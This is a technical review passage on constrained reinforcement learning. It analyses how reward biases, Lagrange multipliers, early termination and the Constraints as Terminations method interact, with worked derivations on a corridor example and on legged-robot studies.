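At γ = 0.99 and τ = 10, a cost of 1 could require a bias of more than 1,000. The method also adds an exploration bonus that switches on near the limit. In a task that can end, a bonus like this given at every step would act as a survival bonus, which would switch on and off as the policy moved towards and away from the limit.

If a constraint's limit is zero, its multiplier can rise but never decrease, because measured cost can't be lower than zero. No fixed bias is then certain to be large enough to keep rewards positive. *Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-legged robot on wheels that learns to stand up with no ordinary reward, only constraints weighted by multipliers. The permitted probability of falling over, hitting the floor with the body or swinging a leg too fast is zero. In training, the multiplier for falling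 soon levelled off because the robot learned to stay up, but those for body contact and leg swing kept growing. The multiplier for the robot's final tilt, which had a small positive limit, rose at first and later decreased.

### The corridor with costs

A large λ can also be a problem when the designer is free to choose any bias. In the corridor from earlier, the agent can walk 5 steps to a goal, enter a pit after 1 step, or idle for 20 steps. Suppose now that three of the five steps to the goal have a cost of 1, while the pit and idling have none. The returns, without discounting, are

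- 5 − 3λ + 5b for the goal,
- −1 + b for the pit,
- −20 + 20b for idling.

At λ = 3 without a bias, the returns for reaching the goal, entering the pit and idling are −4, −1 and −20, so the agent ends the episode by entering the pit. With a bias of 1.2, the returns are 2, 0.2 and 4, so it idles. Reaching the goal is the best choice only for some biases between 0 and 1.2.

*Derivation.* Reaching the goal is better than entering the pit when b > (3λ − 6)/4, and better than idling when b < (25 − 3λ)/15. Both conditions can hold only if λ < 10/3.

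| λ | Goal is best for b between | Smallest b that keeps every step non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 and 1.67 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.75 and 1.47 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 and 1.27 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.75 and 1.07 | 4 |
| 4 | No value | 5 |

As λ rises, the range of useful biases narrows and then disappears. If the bias is chosen to keep every reward non-negative, idling becomes the best policy from about λ = 0.56 onwards. Adding a bias of 1 after dividing by 1 + λ has the same effect, because it is equivalent to adding 1 + λ before the division.

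λ doesn't grow indefinitely in this corridor, because the agent can always avoid the cost. Suppose the limit on the average total cost is 1.5. Walking to the goal costs 3, which is too much, and the pit costs nothing, which leaves the whole allowance unused. The best solution within the limit is to do each half the time, for an average return of 2. This happens at λ = 2, where the goal and the pit have the same penalised return of −1.

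With a bias of 1.2, idling is a better way to avoid cost than the pit. The best solution is now to walk to the goal half the time and idle the other half. Before penalties, walking to the goal returns 11 and idling returns 4, so they tie at λ = (11 − 4)/3 = 7/3. The average cost is again 1.5, but the return under the original reward has fallen from 2 to −7.5. The agent meets its cost limit in both cases, so the designer couldn't detect this drop from the cost figures alone.

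The bias also changes the λ at which the agent meets the limit. This λ rises from 2 at b = 0 to 10/3 at b = 1, because the bias makes the five-step walk more attractive than the pit. Above b = 1, λ falls, reaching zero at b = 5/3, where the agent would idle even without a penalty. A low λ at the end of training can therefore mean that the agent has stopped attempting the task.

An ordinary training run may not settle on such a mixture, since the agent has no reason to choose each policy exactly half the time when their returns are equal. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) keeps adjusting the multipliers according to the reward accumulated so far, and the agent follows the policy that suits the current multipliers. In the corridor, the agent would then alternate between the goal and the pit.

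In a standard CMDP, a reward bias can't change which policies satisfy the cost limit, because it doesn't affect their costs. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) reverses the roles of reward and cost, so the agent minimises cost while keeping its reward above a required level. λ grows early in training because the agent hasn't yet learned the task. In a task that can end, adding a positive constant to that reward without raising the required level would make the constraint easier to satisfy. If the agent needed a return of 50, a survival bonus of 0.5 per step would let it meet the requirement by staying alive for 100 steps.

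### Limits on the total and on the rate

Suppose the crossing robot touches the furniture on 7.5% of its steps, or 15 times in 200 steps. If the limit is 5 contacts per episode, the robot can meet it by falling at step 66, without walking any more carefully. If the limit is 2.5% of steps, falling doesn't help, because the robot still touches the furniture on 7.5% of the steps it takes.

Quitting can still lower the rate if it happens before the part of the episode where costs occur, as when the robot falls in the doorway. An agent can also lower its rate by adding steps with zero cost. In the corridor, a direct walk to the goal has costs on three of its five steps. If the agent idles for 15 steps first, it has costs on three of 20. It would then meet a 15% limit without removing any costs, but its return would fall from 5 to −10.

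Methods sometimes mix the two kinds of limit. Kim and colleagues convert a per-step limit D into a limit of D/(1 − γ), a conversion that is exact only if the episode never ends.

*Derivation.* If an episode lasts T steps and the agent pays an average cost of p per step, the discounted total is p(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). It stays within D/(1 − γ) as long as

p ≤ D/(1 − γ^T).

At γ = 0.99 and D = 0.025, a robot that always fell after 10 steps could touch something with its body on 26% of its steps and still satisfy the limit.

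Kim and colleagues avoid this in their measurements by estimating the discounted total cost as the average cost per step divided by 1 − γ, so a short episode doesn't lower the estimate just by leaving out steps. Ding and colleagues similarly estimate cost as the share of all recorded steps on which the robot exceeds a threshold. But both methods update the policy with cost advantages, which estimate how an action changes future cost. If the cost critic assigns no future cost to a terminated state, an action that ends the episode has a low estimated cost in the update even though it doesn't improve the measured rate.

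A designer can also assign a single cost to the whole episode. In the baselines of *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, the agent receives a cost of 0 or 1 at the first termination or the time limit, whichever comes first. Because this cost doesn't accumulate over time, the agent can't reduce it merely by making the episode shorter. It could still gain by ending the episode before the unwanted event happens, unless the designer counts that ending as a failure too.

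### A survival bonus hidden in the limit

The way a program handles the cost limit can itself create a reward bias. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

Multiplying out the bracket gives a term +λd. Adding this constant once is harmless because every policy receives the same amount. Some programs, however, divide the limit d evenly over the H steps of a full episode and compare each step's cost with d/H.

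*Derivation.* The agent then receives

r − λ(c − d/H) = r − λc + λd/H.

The last term is a survival bonus of λd/H per step. If every episode lasts H steps, the bonus adds up to λd for all policies, so it doesn't change how they rank. If an episode ends early, after T steps, the agent collects only λdT/H.

The constraint functions that Ishihara and colleagues propose have this form. To limit the probability of an event over an episode, they give each step a value equal to the permitted probability, minus 1 if the event occurs, and multiply that value by λ. Their proof that this limits the event's rate treats the length of the episode as fixed. When the agent can change the length, it gains λ times the permitted probability for each additional step without the event. At λ = 10 and a permitted probability of 0.025, this bonus is 0.25 per step, which at γ = 0.99 is equivalent to a termination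 penalty of 25.

Most of their standing-up task had no hidden bonus, because the constraints that applied throughout the episode had limits of zero and those on the final pose applied only at the last step. The termination penalty was explicit, since a fall ended the episode and broke a constraint with its own multiplier. If the robot expects 8 more body contacts, each weighted by 1, and a fall is weighted by 3, falling brings a smaller penalty than continuing. But the multiplier for falls rises as long as the robot keeps falling, and once it exceeds 8, the robot no longer has an incentive to fall. A designer who gives every unwanted ending its own constraint therefore doesn't have to guess the size of the penalty.

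Spreading the limit can also make it much stricter, depending on what the program uses to update λ. In the corridor, a limit of 1.5 spread over 20 steps allows 0.075 per step. Suppose the program updates λ using the difference between cost and allowance, summed over the steps the agent takes. A walk to the goal then exceeds its allowance by 3 − 5 × 0.075 = 2.625. An episode that ends in the pit falls only 0.075 below its allowance, because the agent gets no allowance for the 19 steps it didn't take. To stay within the limit on average, the agent can walk to the goal in only about 1 episode in 36, compared with 1 in 2 under a limit on the total.

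A cost incurred on every step has the opposite effect to a survival bonus. If every step before termination has cost k, the penalty −λk is a negative reward bias, and adding a positive bias b = λk cancels it. If λ is fixed, adding this bias removes the constraint's influence on the agent.

*Derivation.* When λ can change, it compensates for the bias. If the constrained problem has its solution at λ without a bias, the same policy solves it with the bias at λ + b/k, because

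r + b − (λ + b/k)k = r − λk.

The bias then changes the final multiplier but not the final policy. During training, however, the agent stays in the episode too long until λ has risen by b/k.

Many real costs are partly of this kind because they are never zero. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with the Raibo robot, the average cost for up-and-down and tilting movements of the body was 0.32, just under the limit of 0.35. In a Lagrangian method, most of this penalty would act as a negative bias that encouraged the robot to end the episode. Their foot-clearance cost was the negative of the foot's height and averaged −0.11. Subtracting λ times a negative number adds to the reward, so this constraint would act as a survival bonus. Kim and colleagues used a barrier instead of λ, but its slope weights these costs as λ would.

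### How quitting changes λ

An agent that ends episodes early changes its measured cost, which in turn changes λ. If the limit is on total cost, λ and the policy will probably oscillate. In the corridor without a bias, suppose the agent always learns the best policy for the current λ, the limit is 1.5 and the learning rate for λ is 0.2. While the agent walks to the goal, each update raises λ by 0.2 × (3 − 1.5) = 0.3. After seven updates λ reaches 2.1 and the agent switches to the pit. Its cost falls to zero, so the next update lowers λ to 1.8 and the agent returns to the goal. The cost then alternates between 3 and 0. It averages 1.5, although no single policy has that cost. The final policy depends on when the designer stops training.

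With a bias of 1.2, the same updates make λ alternate between 2.1 and 2.4, and the agent alternate between reaching the goal and idling. The costs look the same as before, but a plot of episode length would show the difference, because the episodes now last 5 and 20 steps instead of 5 and 1.

A real agent changes its policy gradually, so each phase would last longer. While it is ending episodes early, it gathers no experience of the later part of the task, so its critics' estimates for that part become outdated. When λ falls, the agent may have to relearn what it could do before.

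When the limit applies to the share of steps with contact, quitting can become permanent. Suppose the robot touches furniture on 7.5% of its steps, the limit is 2.5%, and λ is already high enough to make falling the better choice. If the robot falls sooner but still touches furniture on 7.5% of its steps, λ keeps rising. Each increase lowers the penalised reward and strengthens the robot's incentive to fall, so any fixed bias will eventually be too small to prevent quitting. The process reverses only if the robot learns to avoid contacts or starts to fall before it reaches the furniture.

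A short delay in measuring cost can make either pattern worse. The PPO baseline in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* updates λ from the average cost of newly finished episodes. Suppose 100 simulated robots start together, half fall after 10 steps, and the others walk for 200. An update after 50 steps would include only the short episodes. If those episodes had no cost, λ would decrease even if the robots still walking were far over the limit.

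The rule for updating λ also determines how suddenly the reward changes sign. Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the basic rule, one proportional to the current excess cost and one that responds when the cost is increasing. Both let λ react before a long series of violations has accumulated. In their tests, the proportional term damped the oscillations. Raising the learning rate of the basic rule also removed them, but made λ jump between extremes and reduced the agent's reward. In a task that can end, such jumps could make the same bias too small and then too large within a few updates.

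### What the experiments measured

Much of the evidence on Lagrangian methods comes from tasks in which the agent can't end the episode. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced the most widely used collection, Safety Gym. According to Stooke and colleagues, when a robot reaches its goal, a new one appears and the episode continues until step 1,000. Touching a hazard adds to the cost but doesn't end the episode. A constant in the reward therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return, and a cost limit spread over the 1,000 steps gives every policy the same hidden bonus.

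Stooke and colleagues saw costs oscillate or overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks with the basic multiplier rule. Agents ending episodes early can't have caused this. They attribute it to the rule, which responds late because it sums past violations. Oscillating costs alone therefore don't show that agents in other tasks have an incentive to end episodes early. The designer would also have to check whether episodes get shorter as λ rises.

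Osei's cleaning robot also had episodes of fixed length, 40 steps. It could stop a cheap sensor from detecting dirt by covering the dirt with a rug, which incurred a cost of 1, or by picking it up. If the robot was still carrying dirt at the last step, it incurred another cost of 1. With λ = 2, it stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four pieces to the bin, compared with none before, but it was still carrying a third when the episode ended. Osei attributes this to the robot not yet having learned an efficient route.

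Discounting may have contributed. Picking up dirt gave a reward of 1 immediately, while the penalty of 2 came only at the end. At γ = 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is at least 14 steps away is discounted to less than 1, so picking up a piece and never delivering it could still give a positive return. A reward bias would not have affected this choice, because the episode lasted 40 steps either way. Osei suggests ending the episode after a set number of violations as a stricter alternative, and *CaT (2024)* goes further by converting constraint violations into a probability of termination.

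Ding and colleagues compared methods by reward and violation rate, but neither measure alone is enough to tell whether an agent ends episodes early. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a given position, ordinary PPO earned about 18, PPO-Lagrangian 19, P3O 33 and their own basic method 35. An ideal agent without constraints would earn at least as much as one with constraints, so PPO's low score must reflect how well it learned. PPO-Lagrangian's low score could have the same cause, so it isn't evidence that λ made the reward negative.

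The closest measurement of episode length comes from *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025). Its agents had to collect data and then move to assigned end positions in as few steps as possible. All versions used PPO, with 30 training runs each, and an unsuccessful run counted as the maximum number of steps:

| Treatment of the end condition | Steps to completion |
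|---|---|
| Lagrangian penalty | 18.1 ± 0.8 |
| No penalty | 27.8 ± 0.7 |
| Large fixed penalty for failure | 105.8 ± 33.8 |

The version without a penalty learned fastest, but the Lagrangian version ended with the best policy. The large fixed penalty led to poor and unstable learning. How a designer penalises an ending can therefore strongly affect how long episodes last. These results aren't evidence of early quitting, though, because a short episode here meant the agents had finished the job.

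None of the studies described here varied a reward constant and λ together, and none reported agents ending episodes early because λ had risen. The corridor's thresholds are therefore predictions from arithmetic and still need to be tested with trained agents. Some benchmarks would allow a direct test, such as the one Weights & Biases hosts for SafeLife, a game in which the agent ends a level by reaching an exit. It reports average steps per level alongside reward and success, so a researcher could see whether agents leave sooner as the penalty grows.

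## Constraints enforced by cutting off future reward

Lagrangian methods subtract a penalty for each violation, and the agent continues to collect reward afterwards. In another family of methods, an agent that violates a constraint loses some or all of its future reward. This discourages violations only if the agent expects its future reward to be positive. If it expects zero, it loses nothing by violating the constraint, and if it expects a negative total, it benefits from a violation. A reward bias increases future reward, so in these methods the agent also loses more with each violation.

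### Ending the episode at a violation

In their 2021 paper on early termination, Sun and colleagues convert a CMDP into a problem without a separate constraint, which they call an early-terminated MDP. They assume a deterministic task with a fixed number of steps H and no discounting. The new problem tracks the cumulative cost, and transitions and rewards are unchanged while that cost stays within the limit d. When it exceeds d, the agent enters an absorbing state and receives a termination reward r_e, which the designer chooses. One can then apply any standard algorithm.

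Sun and colleagues prove that if r_e is low enough, the best policy for the new problem is also the best one for the CMDP. A policy that respects the limit never triggers termination, so its return is the same in both problems. A policy that exceeds the limit at step h earns its rewards up to that step plus r_e, so the designer can lower r_e until every such policy earns less than the best permitted one.

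The proposition doesn't say how low r_e must be, but the range of the rewards gives a sufficient value.

*Derivation.* Suppose every reward lies between r_min and r_max, and at least one policy respects the limit. That policy earns at least H·r_min. A policy that violates at step h earns at most h·r_max + r_e. The permitted policy is certain to be better if

r_e < H·r_min − h·r_max.

If r_max is not negative, the strictest case is h = H, so any r_e below −H(r_max − r_min) is low enough for every h. With 32 steps and rewards between −0.1 and 1, any r_e below −35.2 is low enough.

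This result requires a fixed number of steps. In an endless task with discounting, r_e counts for less the later it comes, so no single value is low enough for every h. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, r_e must be below −173 to outweigh 100 steps at the highest reward, and below about −15,000 to outweigh 500 steps.

The result also depends on the task being deterministic. Suppose each episode under a policy has a cost of either 0 or 2, with equal probability. The policy meets a CMDP's limit of 1 on average cost, but early termination would cut off half of its episodes.

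### A bias in place of the termination reward

Instead of lowering r_e, a designer could add a constant to the reward at every step before termination, so that an agent that violates a constraint loses the constant for the rest of the episode. *CaT*, a 2024 paper on turning violations into terminations, credits Sun and colleagues with showing that a high enough minimum reward makes the agent satisfy the constraints, and notes that adding a large enough constant can raise the minimum to that level. Episodes of fixed length are an exception.

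*Derivation.* With a bias b, the permitted policy earns at least H(r_min + b) and the violating one at most h(r_max + b) + r_e. The permitted policy is certain to be better if

b(H − h) > h·r_max − H·r_min + r_e.

The bias counts only for the H − h steps that the violating agent gives up. At h = H the left side is zero, so only r_e can deter a violation on the last step, however large the bias is.

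For 32 steps and rewards between −0.1 and 1, the bias must exceed these values:

| Step of the violation | r_e = 0 | r_e = −20 | r_e = −36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 31 | 34.2 | 14.2 | 0 |
| 32 | No bias is enough | No bias is enough | 0 |

(A zero means that the designer needs no positive bias.)

These are worst cases, in which the violating policy always earns the maximum and the permitted one the minimum. The difference is usually smaller. Suppose r_e is zero, a violation brings an extra reward of 3, and the agent would otherwise earn 0.2 plus the bias on each remaining step. At b = 0.5, violating earns more if at most four steps remain, because four steps would earn only 2.8. At b = 1, it earns more if at most two remain. A larger bias shortens the period in which violating earns more, but that period always includes the last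 step.

An agent can exploit the end of an episode only if it can tell that the end is near, as Pardo and colleagues' Hopper could when its observations included the remaining time. If the time limit only truncates the episode and the critic bootstraps at that point, the agent has no last step to exploit.

Whether the agent receives r_e once or on every step matters for the same reason. Sun and colleagues' reward formula seems to add r_e on every step after the violation, but their proof counts it once, and their pseudocode adds it once and ends the episode. If the agent received r_e on each remaining step, r_e would work like a bias and also fail at the end of the episode.

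### The maze and other tests

Sun and colleagues tested the method in a maze where an agent had 32 steps to get from the centre to a target on the right edge without touching lava. The agent earned 30 for every step at the target and lost 0.1 on every other step. They set r_e to −10.

The sufficient value for this maze is −32 × 30.1, or about −963, because it allows for an agent that collects 30 on every step and then violates. A much smaller penalty is enough to remove an untrained agent's incentive to enter the lava. Without discounting, wandering safely until the end returns −3.2, while stepping into lava at step 5 returns −0.5 + r_e. If r_e were zero, an agent that can't yet find the target would do better to step into the lava. Any r_e below −2.7 makes wandering the better choice, and so would a bias above 0.1.

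The table gives the number of successes out of ten:

| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2 | 2 |
| CPO | 4 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 1 |
| Early termination with a context model | 10 | 8 |

This difference can't be attributed to early termination alone, because Sun and colleagues also gave their agent a context model, which the baselines in the table lacked. The context model is a recurrent network that summarises the last few steps for both the policy and the critic. They added it to help the agent generalise, since the agent sees little of the maze beyond its starting area when episodes end at the first mistake. In a separate test, the context model greatly improved TD3 when the agent always started from the centre.

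Ending episodes early should, in principle, reduce the training an agent needs, since it never has to learn what to do after a violation. Sun and colleagues derive a lower bound on this reduction for deterministic tasks in which the violation is entering a forbidden state. If 100 of the 256 cells in a grid are forbidden, the worst-case loss of reward during learning is at least 1.6 times as large without early termination.

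Three further tasks allowed a certain amount of cost. In one, a simulated car could enter dangerous areas up to 50 times. An agent in such a task would normally need to see how much of its allowance and time is left. Sun and colleagues instead set the allowance to zero and ended the episode at the first cost. On the car task, this gave lower cost and higher reward than showing the agent its remaining allowance. They also note that the method fails if the agent starts inside a ring-shaped area that incurs cost and has to cross it once, because with an allowance of zero the agent can't learn what lies outside.

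In theory, every r_e below the threshold leads to the same best policy, but in practice lower values made the agents more cautious, reducing both cost and reward. An agent that is still learning breaks constraints by accident, and a larger penalty gives it more reason to stay well away from the places where that happens.

Sun and colleagues also removed the survival bonus from the training rewards of Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, and compared training with and without termination at a fall. Agents learned to walk only when a fall ended the episode. Moving forward still earned reward in these tasks, and r_e was −1, so a robot that could make progress would lose reward by falling.

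### Constraints as Terminations

Ending the reward at any violation is too harsh for a robot with dozens of constraints. *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations) instead reduces the reward in proportion to the violation. A violation gives the step a termination probability δ between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the step's reward by 1 − δ and passes δ to the learning algorithm in place of the usual yes-or-no termination signal. The simulation continues, so the robot also gathers experience of how to recover.

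Each constraint i has a quantity c_i that is positive when the robot breaks it. The termination probability is

δ = the largest, over all constraints, of p_i × min(1, c_i/c_i^max),

where a constraint that the robot satisfies contributes zero. Here c_i^max is a running average of the largest recent violations, and p_i is the highest termination probability that the constraint can cause. Hard constraints, such as the ban on knee collisions, have p_i = 1. For soft constraints, such as torque limits, p_i rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

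Changes in p_i and c_i^max both make the constraint stricter over time. Suppose a joint exceeds its torque limit by 1 newton metre. At the start of training, when p_i is 0.05 and the largest recent violations are around 4 newton metres, δ is 0.05 × 1/4, or about 0.013. If p_i has risen to 0.25 and the largest violations have shrunk to 1 newton metre by the end, the same excess gives δ = 0.25 × 1/1 = 0.25.

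Because δ depends only on the worst violation, smaller violations at the same time do not increase it. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which uses the method, treats this as an advantage because designers can add constraints without several small violations adding up to an overwhelming loss.

### When a violation lowers the return

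*Derivation.* The critic's target for an ordinary step is K = r + γV(s′), the reward for the step plus the discounted value of what follows. K is therefore the continuation value, counted from the present step. With a termination probability of δ, the reward becomes (1 − δ)r and the future counts for (1 − δ)γV(s′), so the target is (1 − δ)K. The violation changes the return by

−δK.

It lowers the return only if K is positive.

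Suppose a robot's expected reward is −0.5 on every step of an endless task, so that K = −50 at γ = 0.99. A violation with δ = 0.05 then raises its return by 2.5, and one with δ = 1 raises it by 50, so the robot would learn to violate the constraints.

A bias b adds up to b/(1 − γ) to K, which is 50 for b = 0.5. The table shows how much a violation costs a robot whose continuation value was 10 before the designer added that bias:

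| δ | Cost at K = 10 | Cost at K = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 1 | 10 | 60 |

At δ = 0.05, the bias increases the penalty for a violation by 2.5. A designer who adds the bias only to keep rewards positive therefore also makes the soft constraints much stricter.

*Derivation.* Suppose a violation brings an extra reward g on the same step and leads to the same next state. It pays if (1 − δ)(K + g) > K, which means

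g > δK/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.05, the robot would exceed its torque limit for any gain above 0.53 if K = 10, but only for a gain above 3.2 if K = 60. With δ = 1, a violation is never worthwhile while K is positive. A soft constraint also becomes stricter as the robot improves, because a better robot has a higher continuation value. In a Lagrangian method, the penalty for a violation changes only if λ changes.

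The full 50 applies only to a robot that expects no further violations.

*Derivation.* If every step has the same termination probability δ, the discounted value of the bias is V = (1 − δ)(b + γV), which gives

V = (1 − δ)b / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

For b = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this is 50 at δ = 0, about 25 at δ = 0.01, 8 at δ = 0.05, 1.5 at δ = 0.25, and 0 at δ = 1. The bias therefore has little influence on an untrained robot that breaks some constraint on nearly every step, and much more on a trained one. A low initial p_i leaves the untrained robot with more reward to lose.

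### What the robot experiments found

*CaT* trained a small four-legged robot, Solo-12, to follow commanded speeds in simulation. The table gives results on flat ground, averaged over four training runs:

| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every constraint hard | 0 | – |
| Early termination at any violation | 0 | – |
| N-P3O | 593.2 ± 49.5 | 8% ± 1% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 682.9 ± 5.8 | 0.5% ± 0.3% |

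N-P3O is a version of P3O, the fixed-penalty method. It converged only after the researchers moved two of the style constraints, on foot timing and the number of feet on the ground, into its reward. They built N-P3O themselves, so the gap may partly reflect how well they adapted P3O.

*CaT* suggests that early termination failed completely because the robot always breaks some constraint at the start, so it never receives any reward to learn from. With more than 60 constraint terms, the robot gains nothing if it stops violating one while still violating another. A larger bias wouldn't have helped, because it would also have been multiplied by zero. The early-termination baseline imitates Sun and colleagues' rule but lacks their context model, so its score isn't a test of their whole method.

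A second version of the method made the task itself a constraint, so the robot lost future reward when it strayed from the commanded speed. In principle, such a robot needs only a constant reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step gives a robot that never violates a constraint a continuation value of 100, and every departure from the commanded speed lowers that value. In tests on the real robot, this version crossed the obstacles in 91% of attempts, compared with 79% for the version with a speed-tracking reward, but it exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time instead of 0.5%.

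Most of the gap came from climbing stairs sideways, where the version with the tracking reward often stood still. *CaT* suggests that the other version was more willing to explore unsafe movements to complete its task. A possible reason is that standing still breaks no safety limit and so preserves the continuation value, unless failing to move is itself a violation. The experiments didn't vary the constant in the reward, so they don't show how much it contributes to the robot's caution.

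### Whether positive rewards cost any generality

*CaT* assumes that rewards are never negative and describes this as "without loss of generality" for any reward with a lower bound. Adding a constant can make such a reward non-negative, but it may also change which policy is best, even if all the original rewards were already positive.

*Derivation.* Let S(π) be the expected discounted length of the episode when each step counts only as far as the reward has survived up to and including it. Adding b changes a policy's return from J(π) to J(π) + b·S(π). A careful policy that never breaks a constraint has S = 100 at γ = 0.99. A fast policy with δ = 0.01 on every step has

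S = 0.99/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 49.7.

If the careful policy earns 1 per step and the fast one 3, their returns are:

| Bias | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 149 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 174 |
| 1 | 200 | 199 |
| 2 | 300 | 249 |

The best policy changes at a bias of about 0.98. Positive rewards keep the agent from violating constraints when it gains nothing by doing so, but the size of the constant determines whether it violates them to go faster. The claim of generality does hold when the task never ends and the comparison is limited to policies that never violate a constraint. S is then the same for all of them, so the constant can't change their ranking.

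Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, identify what the constant does. They study the same scaling of present and future reward, with 1 − δ as the probability that the reward continues. Discounting can be interpreted as a random deadline that falls on each step with probability 1 − γ if it hasn't already come. They ask the agent to maximise reward while keeping the probability of surviving until this deadline above some level ρ. This probability is (1 − γ)S(π), which is 1 for the careful policy and about 0.5 for the fast one.

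They prove that the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint enters the problem as a constant added to every reward.

*Derivation.* The Lagrangian for a multiplier η is

(1 − γ)J(π) + η[(1 − γ)S(π) − ρ] = (1 − γ)[J(π) + η·S(π)] − ηρ.

The last term is the same for every policy, and the expression in brackets is the return with a bias of η. Choosing a reward bias is therefore the same as setting a fixed multiplier by hand. In the example, if the designer requires a survival probability of 0.9, any bias above 0.98 makes the agent choose the policy that meets this requirement.

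A multiplier set this way may happen to be large enough. Milosevic and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles to walk, using a reward of 1 − f, where f is a measure of effort between 0 and 1. The 1 already acts as a survival incentive, so they trained without adjusting a multiplier. The humanoid's gait was about as realistic as the best gait from an established method. It reached its most realistic gait after 21 million steps, while the established method took 90 million. They didn't compare different constants, so this doesn't show that 1 was the right size.

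Fixing the survival probability also doesn't limit the total cost. Suppose a cost of c lets the reward continue with probability e^(−c). A policy that accumulates a cost of 0.69 before the deadline in every episode survives with probability 0.5. So does a policy that accumulates nothing in half its episodes and 1,000 in the other half, although its average cost is 500. Milosevic and colleagues prove that a fixed survival probability allows an arbitrarily large total cost. Raising the bias therefore makes the agent value survival more but doesn't guarantee that it meets a cost budget.

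### Penalties that a violation makes cheaper

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, raise a further problem with penalties. They used Constraints as Terminations to train a four-legged robot in simulated lunar gravity to walk towards a target and bring the tip of its arm to a given position and angle. The method multiplies the whole reward by 1 − δ, including any penalties on power use and jerky commands, so those penalties shrink when the robot breaks a constraint.

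The problem arises because movements that use more power also tend to violate constraints, as when high torque exceeds the torque limit. Suppose a gentle movement has a power penalty of 1 and δ = 0, and a violent one has a penalty of 2 and δ = 0.6. Scaling by 1 − δ reduces the violent movement's penalty to 0.8, while the gentle movement's stays at 1. If the reward consisted of this penalty alone, the robot would get a higher reward by breaking the constraint.

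Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues conclude that penalties create a local incentive to violate constraints, and that every reward term should therefore be non-negative. The continuation value shows that this rule is stricter than necessary.

*Derivation.* Let the reward be r⁺ − wψ, where r⁺ is the task reward, ψ the power used and w its weight. A violation costs the agent

δ(r⁺ − wψ + γV(s′)).

The penalty on the present step reduces the loss from a violation by δwψ, and expected penalties on later steps reduce it further by lowering V(s′). But the agent gains from a violation only if the whole expression in brackets is negative. If a robot receives a task reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.4 on every step, its continuation value at γ = 0.99 is 60 instead of 100. A violation with δ = 0.25 then reduces its expected return by 15 instead of 25. The penalties weaken the constraint by 40%, but it still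 discourages violations. A sufficiently large task reward or bias would therefore keep the constraint working, even if some terms remain negative.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also point out that the penalty disappears at δ = 1, so the robot has no incentive to limit its power use on that step. Their own rewards have the same weakness, because multiplying a positive reward by zero also removes it.

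Their remedy replaces each penalty with a reward, w·e^(−ψ/μ), where μ sets how quickly the reward falls as ψ grows. The reward equals w when the robot uses no power and approaches zero as power rises. Hämäläinen and colleagues recommended the same kind of replacement for squared costs. With w and μ both 1, the gentle movement in the example earns 0.37 and the violent one earns 0.4 × 0.14, or 0.05, so the constraint works as intended.

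### The bias inside a non-negative reward

*Derivation.* The replacement can be written as

w·e^(−ψ/μ) = w − w(1 − e^(−ψ/μ)).

The first part is a constant, and the second is a penalty between 0 and w. For small ψ, the penalty is close to (w/μ)ψ, which is proportional to power like an ordinary penalty. The non-negative reward is therefore roughly the old penalty plus a reward bias of w.

In the lunar robot's reward, the two power terms have weights of 0.5 and 0.2 per second, and the two terms for smooth commands have weights of 0.2 and 0.25. Together they add a bias of 1.15 per second. The policy acts 50 times a second, so the bias is 0.023 per step, or 2.3 over an endless task at γ = 0.99. A stability reward adds at most 0.4 per second, depending on the robot's posture. Perfect tracking of the target earns 5 per second, or 10 over an endless task.

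The constant is small compared with the reward for perfect tracking, but it makes up most of the reward when the robot is far from its target. The tracking reward multiplies a factor for the arm's distance by one for the body's distance, and both fall off exponentially. At 2.5 metres the product is at most about 0.0004 per second, so almost all of the robot's reward there comes from the terms for power, smoothness and stability. If the robot stands still, a violation with δ = 0.25 reduces its power and smoothness rewards by about 0.6. If ordinary penalties replaced these terms, its continuation value at that distance could be close to zero or negative, and the constraints would have little effect. The rule may therefore have mattered for this robot, even though it isn't necessary in general.

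The same constant rewards a robot for staying still, because a motionless robot uses no power and issues perfectly smooth commands. The trained policy did not get stuck this way. On easy terrain, it brought the tip of the robot's arm to within 3.2 centimetres of the target on average. During training, targets started close to the robot and moved further away, so the policy would have learned early that tracking earns more reward than standing still.

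Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues didn't test the rule separately. They trained four policies and varied only the constraints, measuring how much of the time each policy broke a limit:

| Limit | All constraints | No speed limit | No posture limit | Hard constraints only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body speed | 11.6% | 21.8% | 12.8% | 22.7% |
| Leg posture | 6.5% | 7.9% | 52.9% | 38.6% |
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 0.001% | 0.001% | 13.9% |

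Removing a constraint usually led the robot to break that limit much more often, so the constraints influenced its movements. All four policies used the same non-negative rewards, so the results can't show what would have happened with penalties. An earlier version of the work, *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), used a different reward and had larger tracking errors. But the later study also changed the constraints and the terrain, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone.

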